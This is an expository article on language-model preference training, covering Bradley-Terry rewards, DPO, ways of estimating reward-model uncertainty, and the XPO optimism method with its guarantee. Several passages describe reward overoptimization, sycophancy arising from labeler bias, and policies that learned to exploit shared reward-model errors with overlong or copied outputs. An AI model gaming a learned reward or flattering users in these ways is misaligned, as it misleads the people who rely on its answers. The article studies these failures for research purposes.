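# Optimistic exploration, pessimistic regularization and human queries in language model preference training

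## Preference training and three responses to an uncertain reward

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which the model learns from judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from qualitative comparisons of behaviors instead of numerical rewards. Researchers applied it to simulated control tasks and games before InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, made it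 a standard step in building chat assistants.

Comparisons are appealing because the alternatives are hard. A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually leaves gaps in it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a helpful or tactful answer. People can write example answers instead, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two candidates is often much easier than composing an ideal answer.

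The reward learned from such judgments is an estimate. It can be good near the responses that labelers compared often, but elsewhere it is closer to a guess. A labeler is a person, or a model standing in for one (a simulated labeler), that chooses the better response. A training method can seek out the uncertain responses (optimism), keep the model away from them (pessimism), or select them for labeling. Each prompt and pair of responses sent to a labeler is a query.

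Developers now supplement human comparisons with AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the preference labels, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a checker can confirm correctness but can't measure helpfulness, tone or style. Human feedback is still central to this later training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, although developers now often add synthetic data generated from written specifications of the model's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

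### From a comparison to a reward

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave feedback on the output of 21 language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. A training set records the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, but not how much better the second answer was or whether the participant chose it for the name or the cautious advice.

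To turn such records into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes, and the chance that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Because only the difference counts, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A reward of 1.0 has no meaning until it stands next to the reward of another response to the same prompt. The assumption also excludes circular preferences, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out.

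A reward model is a network fitted to the comparisons. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and give it a final layer that outputs a single score. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which pushes the score of the preferred response up relative to the rejected one, hardest where the model has the order wrong. If the network's internal features stay fixed and only the last layer learns, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. That special case matters later, because statisticians know how to put error bars on a logistic regression.

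### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Given a reward model, preference training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, subtracts $\beta$ times the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. If the penalty is too weak, the learned reward can keep rising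 while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

The standard two-stage procedure hands this problem to a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the penalty and adjusts the network in small steps. Yet the objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

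The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, concentrate on small values because they want the model to find responses that the reference policy would hardly ever produce. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it means summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for text.

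Rafailov and colleagues got around the sum by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

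$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training the policy on this loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, and each update gives more weight to pairs that this reward orders wrongly. But DPO has no standalone reward to which one could add or subtract an error bar, so optimism or pessimism has to be introduced by changing the loss itself.

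### Where the comparisons come from

Offline preference training uses a set of comparisons completed before training begins. The reference policy or another model generates two responses to each prompt, labelers choose between them, and the policy trains on their choices. Online preference training collects comparisons during training. In the usual loop, as Xie and colleagues describe it, the current policy generates two responses to a new prompt, and a human or simulated labeler picks one. The pair is added to the dataset, and training on the enlarged dataset with the DPO loss produces the policy for the next round.

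The literature also uses "online" more loosely, for any method that samples from the current policy during training. By this definition, PPO is online even when its reward model was trained only on old comparisons. The samples add no information about what labelers prefer, but they let the algorithm measure the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own responses. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in its dataset, so it does not measure how much probability the policy shifts onto responses nobody compared. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a policy can fit the data well and still choose bad responses outside it.

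Song and colleagues formalized this difference in a theorem. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stays below some bound for every policy and every response. For PPO-style training, the bound needs to hold only for policies within a limited KL distance of the reference. They also built a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to offline comparisons and draws unlabeled samples only to control the KL penalty. It outperformed plain DPO at summarizing Reddit posts.

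That ratio is the usual yardstick for how much a dataset reveals about a policy. Song and colleagues take its maximum. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, take its average over the policy's own responses and call it the coverage coefficient:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

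A policy identical to the reference has a coefficient of 1. Suppose the reference gives some response a probability of 1 percent and training raises it to 50 percent, scaling everything else down evenly. The coefficient is then about 25. The response that makes up half of the trained model's output appears only about twice in 100 comparisons drawn from the reference policy on that prompt. The KL penalty penalizes the average log ratio, which is only 1.6.

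Guarantees for offline algorithms depend on which policy's coefficient enters the bound. In the favorable case, which theorists call single-policy concentrability, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy grows with that policy's own coefficient. The algorithm can then match a good policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Huang and colleagues note that non-pessimistic algorithms typically have a weaker guarantee, in which the number of comparisons grows with the largest coefficient of any policy under consideration.

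### Why a reward estimate can be wrong

The simplest reason for uncertainty in a learned reward is too few comparisons. Uncertainty that more comparisons would reduce is called epistemic uncertainty. Under standard assumptions, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. It also varies across answers, and a reward model's estimates can be precise for ordinary answers but very imprecise for a style of answer that the reference policy rarely gives.

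Labelers also disagree at random, and the same labeler may choose differently on another day. The Bradley-Terry model includes this randomness. With a reward gap of 0.8, a labeler picks the worse response 31 percent of the time, and the majority of nine independent labels is still wrong in about 11 percent of cases. Some analyses multiply the reward gap by a reliability factor for each labeler, so a careful labeler with a factor of 3 would err on the same pair only 8 percent of the time. This noise makes labels less informative and slows learning, but it averages out. By contrast, labelers with different values disagree in a stable way, and a single reward fitted to all of them blends their views. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an average is the right thing to estimate.

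Labeler bias is a systematic gap between how good a response looks to a labeler and how good it is. Sycophancy is the standard example, since human feedback can reward agreement and flattery over accuracy, as *Who's in Charge?* notes. Replacing people with a simulated labeler may not remove the bias, because a model that imitates human raters can inherit their biases, a risk that *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) raises. Collecting more labels does not help either, because the estimate converges on how good the response looks.

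Optimism, pessimism and uncertainty-based queries all address the first of these errors, which comes from having too few comparisons. Each needs an error bar for the reward, which in practice comes from an ensemble of reward models or a similar estimator. The error bar reflects how much the reward could vary and still fit the data.

### One example, three choices

Take a prompt with three candidate responses, each with an estimated reward and a standard deviation for its epistemic uncertainty.

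| Response | Estimate | Estimate plus one standard deviation | Estimate minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A method that ignores uncertainty picks A. Optimism adds the standard deviation and picks B, at 1.4 against 1.1 for A. If B really is that good, new labels will confirm it and the policy will have found something better than A. If B is poor, the labels will lower its estimate after a few bad responses. Optimism therefore depends on online training, since without new labels its mistakes would never be corrected. Pessimism subtracts the standard deviation and picks A, at 0.9 against 0.2 for B. This is the natural choice when the dataset is closed, but B may be the best of the three responses, and that would go undiscovered.

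A query rule chooses which pair of responses to label. The least certain comparison is A against B. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability is about 63 percent that A is better than B and 84 percent that B is better than C, and A is almost certainly better than C. The variance of the reward difference, a common score for choosing queries, would not distinguish A against B from B against C. It is 0.37 for both pairs because B contributes nearly all of it. A against B is less certain only because the two reward estimates are closer together.

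Here optimism and the query rule both lead to B, but they can disagree. If B's estimate drops to 0.2 and its error stays wide, optimism favors A, because A's optimistic value is 1.1 and B's is 0.8. The least certain comparison becomes B against C, and a rule that always queries the least certain comparison would use a label to rank two responses that are both probably worse than A.

None of these calculations corrects for labeler bias. Suppose labelers overrate A because it flatters the user, and A's true value is 0.1. The estimate is still 1.0 ± 0.1, the pessimistic choice is still A, and further comparisons only narrow the error bar around the wrong number.

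## How a reward model's uncertainty is measured

A standard reward model returns one score per response, with no estimate of its uncertainty. Researchers estimate this uncertainty in four main ways: they train several reward models, attach many small networks to one model, apply a formula from linear regression, or count how often similar responses have appeared. Each method takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that should be large where comparisons are scarce.

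### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of $K$ reward models trained on the same comparisons with some random element varied, such as the initial weights or the sample of comparisons each one sees. Many settings of a network's weights fit a finite dataset about equally well, and they can disagree on new responses. The average score $\bar r$ serves as the estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

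$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Training $K$ complete models takes $K$ times as much computation, so most groups vary only a small part of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, covers three versions that need less computation. The first places 20 small output networks, or heads, on top of a single frozen language model. The second trains eight low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights spread through the layers. The third uses dropout, switching off random parts of the final features of one DPO-trained model 20 times to produce 20 versions of the implicit reward. LoRA and dropout need more computation than heads on a frozen model, so the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

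Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the standard deviation across ensemble members can overstate their disagreement. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so each member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them −1 and −2. Both put the first response ahead by 1, yet the standard deviation for each response is 2.1. The remedy is a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which keeps every member's scores centered on zero.

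Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimated variance as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members. This is 71 percent for five members, 32 percent for 20 and 14 percent for 100.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network packs a large ensemble into one model by giving it an extra input, an index that selects a member. The query system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) has a reward model of about nine billion parameters with 100 pairs of small heads. In each pair, one head has random weights that never change (the "prior" network) and the other learns from the comparisons. An index of 0 returns the ordinary estimate, and an index from 1 to 100 adds the outputs of the corresponding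 pair to it.

The fixed random heads are meant to keep the ensemble members' scores different where data are missing. Each trained head learns to offset its fixed random head near responses that labelers have compared often, so the 100 scores converge there. Far from the data, the trained heads haven't learned this offset, and the scores stay spread out. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* uses a penalty on moving each head away from its random starting weights for the same purpose.

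Asghari and colleagues say the additional parameters make up well under 5 percent of the model. Training also takes little compute, because the main network stays frozen while the 100 heads learn. But all 100 heads use the same features, so they can't capture uncertainty about anything those features leave out.

### Linear confidence widths

If only the last layer of the reward model learns, the reward is $\theta^\top f$, where $f$ is the vector of features that the frozen network computes for a prompt and response. A comparison then carries information only about the direction in which the features of its two responses differ. The matrix $H$ adds this information up, and the width $u$ follows from it:

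$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i}(f_{w,i}-f_{l,i})(f_{w,i}-f_{l,i})^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{f^\top H^{-1} f}.$$

The sum is over the comparisons, $f_w$ and $f_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant.

Suppose there are only two features, length and number of citations, and $\lambda = 1$. Labelers have made 99 comparisons, all between responses that differ by one unit of length and have the same number of citations. The width is then 0.1 for one unit of length and 1.0 for one citation. Another comparison of lengths would change almost nothing, but a single comparison of responses that differ only by one citation would cut the width for citations to 0.71.

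A full derivation weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic function at the predicted reward gap, so near ties count most. *RewardUQ* omits these weights because they change with $\theta$, which would require recomputing the whole sum each time. In this simpler version, the labels don't affect the width, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the product unchanged.

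This estimator is attractive because a theorem bounds its error. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result that the true $\theta$ lies, with high probability, in an ellipsoid around the estimate. The error in any reward is then at most the width times a multiplier. But the multiplier grows with the number of features and with the factor $2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the size of $\theta$. At $B = 5$ this factor is about 150. It grows with $B$ because when rewards lie far apart, labelers nearly always choose the same response, and their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

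Nobody uses multipliers of that size in practice; *RewardUQ*, for example, sets the multiplier to 0.5 for the linear width. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the given features, which nobody can check for a language model. The computation takes only one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix, which has about 17 million entries for 4,096 features.

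### Counts

In the simplest case, each possible response is a separate item with a feature of its own. The width then becomes

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the response has appeared in the data. This is exact if labelers rate responses one at a time. For comparisons it is a simplification, since they never fix the level of a single reward.

Long responses almost never recur word for word, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore estimate a pseudo-count with a "coin-flipping network". Each time a response appears in the data, the method attaches a new list of random values, each +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the list from the response's features. Because the values are random, the best prediction for a response seen $m$ times is the average of its $m$ lists. The mean square of that average is about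 $1/m$, and its square root is the width. A response seen once gets a width of 1, and one seen 100 times gets about 0.1. Because the network works on features, similar responses add to each other's pseudo-counts.

This estimator takes very little compute, since its network has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 20 units, and takes the last hidden state of a frozen language model as input. However, it measures only novelty, and a response can be novel even when there is little doubt about its quality. The ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy can also stand in for a count, as it does in the chi-squared penalty.

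### From an error bar to a bonus, a penalty or a query score

The earlier example added one standard deviation for optimism and subtracted one for pessimism, but the multiple is usually a free setting. Hahami and colleagues derive a correction from the training objective, in which the policy's probabilities depend on $e^{r/\beta}$. For the bonus, they average this factor over all plausible rewards. High rewards dominate the average, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. For the penalty, they imagine an adversary who may shift the distribution of plausible rewards downward but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the results are mirror images:

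$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Response B from the earlier example has an estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. At $\beta = 0.5$ its effective reward is 1.16 with the bonus and 0.44 with the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$ the values are 2.6 and −1.0, a correction of 1.8 in either direction. If the variance was estimated from five ensemble members, that correction would have a standard error of about 1.3. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that tying the adversary's cost to the coefficient of the KL penalty is a convenience, and the two could differ.

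Their general formula for the penalty, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, contains several older rules as special cases. With a very large $\beta$ it gives the ensemble's average score, and with a very small one it gives the lowest score of any member. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the average minus a tunable multiple of the variance. Using this last rule as an approximation for other distributions can make the penalty too large. If eight of ten members score a response at 1 and two score it at −1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the general formula gives −0.84, but the normal approximation gives about −3, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a small ensemble gives an even less reliable estimate of the distribution's finer shape than of its variance.

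A query score depends on the uncertainty of a comparison. One way to measure this uncertainty is to have each ensemble member predict the probability that the labeler will choose the first response, and take the variance of these predictions. Asghari and colleagues send the labeler the pair with the highest variance among 16 sampled responses. Using probabilities gives less weight to disagreements that would not change the labeler's choice. Two members that estimate the reward gap at 4 and 6 predict 98.2 and 99.8 percent, while two that estimate it at −1 and 1 predict 27 and 73 percent, although the estimates differ by 2 in both cases.

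### Early tests: members that share their errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. They copied one pretrained model, gave each copy a new random final layer and its own random subset of the data, and fine-tuned the whole network. They then used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons to label, each time from 16 random candidates. Selecting by the variance between members, or by either of two other rules, did no better than selecting at random.

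To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were to blame, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error was at most 0.36. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that choices it gave an 80 percent probability were made about 80 percent of the time. An ensemble can thus estimate its overall error rate well but still be poor at identifying which comparisons it gets wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they were all fine-tuned from a single pretrained model.

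Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. Fine-tuning each five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

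Differences emerged once a reward model was used to select responses. One reward model picked the response it scored highest from several sampled for a prompt, and the other reward models then scored that response. Those built on a different pretrained model gave it markedly lower scores than those that shared the selecting model's pretraining, which were therefore overestimating many of the same responses. An ensemble of reward models with the same pretraining would underestimate uncertainty where selection had favored an error. The gap did not close at larger model sizes.

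Ensembles with separately pretrained members gave better results than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. But even separately pretrained members shared some errors. All members of one ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that never answered the question. Policies trained against ensembles learned to produce outputs that every member rewarded, such as formulaic assistant answers and overlong summaries. Pretraining five models also takes a lot of compute, and the estimators that need less start from a single pretrained model. A linear width accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the features. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection to analytic uncertainty sets in general.

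Later results are more favorable. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) has each model predict a distribution of scores to capture randomness in preferences, and uses disagreement between models to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It reports that rewards with low uncertainty were far more reliable and led to better-aligned policies.

### The 2026 comparisons

Hahami and colleagues compare the rules only in theory, so they have no calibration results of their own. They explain that calibration matters because a multiplier fixed by theory, unlike a hand-tuned one, can't compensate for error bars that are uniformly too narrow or too wide. They also attribute part of the miscalibration to the usual training data, where a labeler's slight preference and a near-certain one are recorded the same way.

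*RewardUQ* evaluates head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout models and linear heads trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, using base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It tests them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies, was typically below 0.10. A second measure checks the upper and lower limits that the error bars imply for each choice probability. The error in these limits was typically below 0.04, except for the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter model, where it rose sharply.

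These figures are less reassuring than they look. The second measure counts only violations, so a model that gave every comparison a range of 0 to 100 percent would have zero error. Both measures average over groups of comparisons, and Gleave and Irving's ensemble also passed that kind of test. The researchers also chose their training settings partly by requiring low calibration error on validation data.

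*RewardUQ* also uses a more demanding score, which rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident when the error bars of the two responses do not overlap. The linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the estimator. Methods with a frozen network improved considerably when that network had already been trained as a reward model. The study did not use any of the estimates to train a policy, so it did not test how reliable they remain once a policy is optimized for high rewards.

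### Why a consistent labeler bias stays invisible

Labelers with bias $b(x,y)$ choose as if the reward were $r^*(x,y) + b(x,y)$. With more comparisons, all members of an ensemble converge on this sum, up to a constant for each prompt, and their disagreement shrinks. Resampling the data does not reveal the bias, since every resample contains it. The trained heads of an epistemic neural network learn to offset their random partners whether or not the labels are biased. The linear width and the pseudo-count do not depend on the labels, so they cannot reveal the bias either. In the example with 99 comparisons of length, the width for length is 0.1 even if the labelers always picked the longer response out of habit.

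Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a model trained on 60,000 comparisons of article summaries learned to copy the article's opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed labelers who, under time pressure, had treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. An ensemble trained on those labels would have had ample evidence that copying was good, and little reason for its members' predictions about copying to differ.

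Calibration tests also miss labelers' bias if the test labels come from the same kind of labeler as the training labels. A model that perfectly predicts a hurried labeler's choices has a calibration error of zero on that labeler's comparisons. Detecting the bias requires judgments that don't share it, such as those of people with enough time to check each summary against the article.

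## Exploratory Preference Optimization: an optimism bonus in the DPO loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes online DPO optimistic by adding one term to its loss. The term uses only the policy's probabilities, so XPO needs no ensemble, confidence width or count.

### Why sampling from the current model can fail

Online DPO explores passively, relying on the current policy to occasionally produce an unusual response. Xie and colleagues prove that this can be far too slow, using an example with one prompt and two responses. Response $a$ has reward 1 and response $b$ has reward 0.5, but the reference policy almost always produces $b$ and gives $a$ a probability of only $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

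Online DPO starts from the reference policy, so both responses in a round are nearly always $b$. When $b$ is compared with itself, the two log ratios in the DPO loss are equal and the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. The policy therefore does not change, and the next round will probably produce the same pair. The chance of drawing $a$ in each round is at most $2\varepsilon$, so after $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds there is still a roughly 37 percent chance that $a$ has never been drawn. Until $a$ is drawn, every policy the algorithm produces falls short of the best achievable regularized reward (reward minus KL penalty) by at least 1/8.

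That number of rounds is 259 at $\beta = 0.02$, about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$ and about 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is less than two, so the result is trivial there. The difficulty depends on $\beta$ relative to the rewards, so multiplying both rewards by ten would make $\beta = 0.1$ as hard as $\beta = 0.01$ is here.

The growth is exponential because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio. A policy that always answers $a$ gains 1/2 in reward and incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$, however small $\beta$ is. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes rarer responses worth adopting, but finding one by random sampling takes about $1/\varepsilon = e^{1/(8\beta)}$ draws.

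Offline DPO fails in the same way, and so does iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of comparisons from each policy and updates less often. Xie and colleagues say PPO-style training also has this problem. Song and colleagues found that sampling from the current policy helps control the KL penalty, but it can't help with a response the policy never produces.

The case is artificial because its two responses have nothing in common, so labels on $b$ give no information about $a$. A language model generalizes between responses, and training on related answers may raise the probability of a good one that it has never sampled. The proposition proves that passive exploration can fail badly, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does in practice.

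### The algorithm

XPO begins with the reference policy and an empty dataset. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$. Sample one response, $y_t$, from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_t$, from the reference policy.
2. Have a labeler choose the better response, and add the labeled pair to the dataset.
3. Take as the next policy the one that minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_{i \le t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \le t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

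After $T$ rounds, XPO returns whichever of its policies has the highest regularized reward, which developers can estimate on validation data.

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss over all comparisons so far. The first sum is new. Because training minimizes the total, a positive $\alpha$ lowers the probability of the responses that came from the reference policy. Adding this term to online DPO takes a one-line code change. Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* implements the method in TRL, a library for training language models, where it combines the DPO loss with a reward model.

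In the two-response case, let $\beta = 0.01$ and suppose, as the proof does, that the algorithm can choose only between the reference policy and the best policy. The best policy gives $b$ a probability of about $e^{-37.5}$. The first round most likely compares $b$ with $b$, in which case the DPO loss is the same for both policies. The new term then favors the best policy, because $\log \pi(b)$ is about −37.5 for that policy and almost 0 for the reference policy. XPO switches to the best policy after this first round, and in the second round a labeler compares $a$ with $b$.

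Now suppose the guess was wrong and labelers prefer $b$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the new term gives the policy that answers $a$ an advantage of 0.0375 per round. A single label for $b$ raises that policy's DPO loss by 0.28 relative to the reference policy's, so XPO returns to the reference policy. But the new term keeps accumulating, and in the ninth round XPO tries $a$ again. $\alpha$ therefore determines how often XPO retries a response that has already lost a comparison.

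Drawing the second response from the reference policy also matters because, according to Xie and colleagues, drawing both from the current policy can leave the algorithm stuck when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. If the current policy has settled on one answer, the algorithm would compare that answer with itself, as online DPO does above. The guarantee also holds if the second response comes from another fixed policy or from a random mixture of all policies so far.

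### Why lowering a probability is optimistic

It isn't obvious that pushing down the reference policy's responses has anything to do with optimism. The link is the equation from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Rearranged for the best policy $\pi_r$ under a reward $r$, it reads

$$V_r(x) = \beta \log Z(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The value of a prompt, $V_r(x)$, is the highest regularized reward that any policy can achieve on it. Under the policy that achieves this maximum, every response's reward minus its KL penalty equals $V_r(x)$.

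In an example with $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy gives a common response 90 percent probability and a rare one 10 percent. If their rewards are 1 and 2, the best policy gives them 55 and 45 percent, and its value is 1.25. If the rare response's reward is 3 instead, the best policy gives the common response only 14 percent, and its value rises to 1.93. In both cases the value equals $1 - 0.5\log(\pi/0.9)$, where $\pi$ is the best policy's probability of the common response.

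Any policy therefore has an implied value. With the reward of the common response fixed at 1, a policy that gives it 14 percent probability is optimal only if the alternative has a reward of 3. Each reduction of 1 in the log probability of a reference response raises the implied value by $\beta$. The DPO part of the loss favors policies whose implied rewards fit the labels. Among policies that fit about equally well, the added term selects the one with the highest implied value, which means acting on the most favorable reward consistent with the data.

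Averaged over many samples, the term equals $-\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the new one, up to a constant, so minimizing the loss pushes the policy away from the reference. The term doesn't specify where the freed probability should go. With only two responses, probability taken from one must go to the other, but a language model can move it to an excellent answer or to gibberish, and only the labels and the way the network generalizes distinguish the two. Reversing the term's sign produces pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to known responses.

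Xie and colleagues derive the identity by treating text generation as a sequence of decisions, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The identity holds for every individual response because each new token leads to exactly one next state. It no longer does if something random happens between the model's actions, such as an unpredictable user reply in the middle of a conversation. Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO loss would then need further changes.

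### The guarantee

Write $J_\beta$ for regularized reward, $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximizes it and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that XPO returns. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the theorem bounds the shortfall by

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}.$$

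Here $\Pi$ is the policy class, the set of policies that training can reach, and $|\Pi|$ is its size. For language models, $\Pi$ consists of the policies that a fixed architecture gives under every possible setting of its weights, and a measure of complexity replaces $|\Pi|$.

The theorem assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that the policy class contains $\pi^*$, and that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ is at most $V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in the class and every response. Without a limit on how far a policy can depart from the reference, it could drive the probability of a reference sample toward zero and the new term toward minus infinity.

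The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard the policy class is to explore. For a single prompt it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\; \sup_{y}\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

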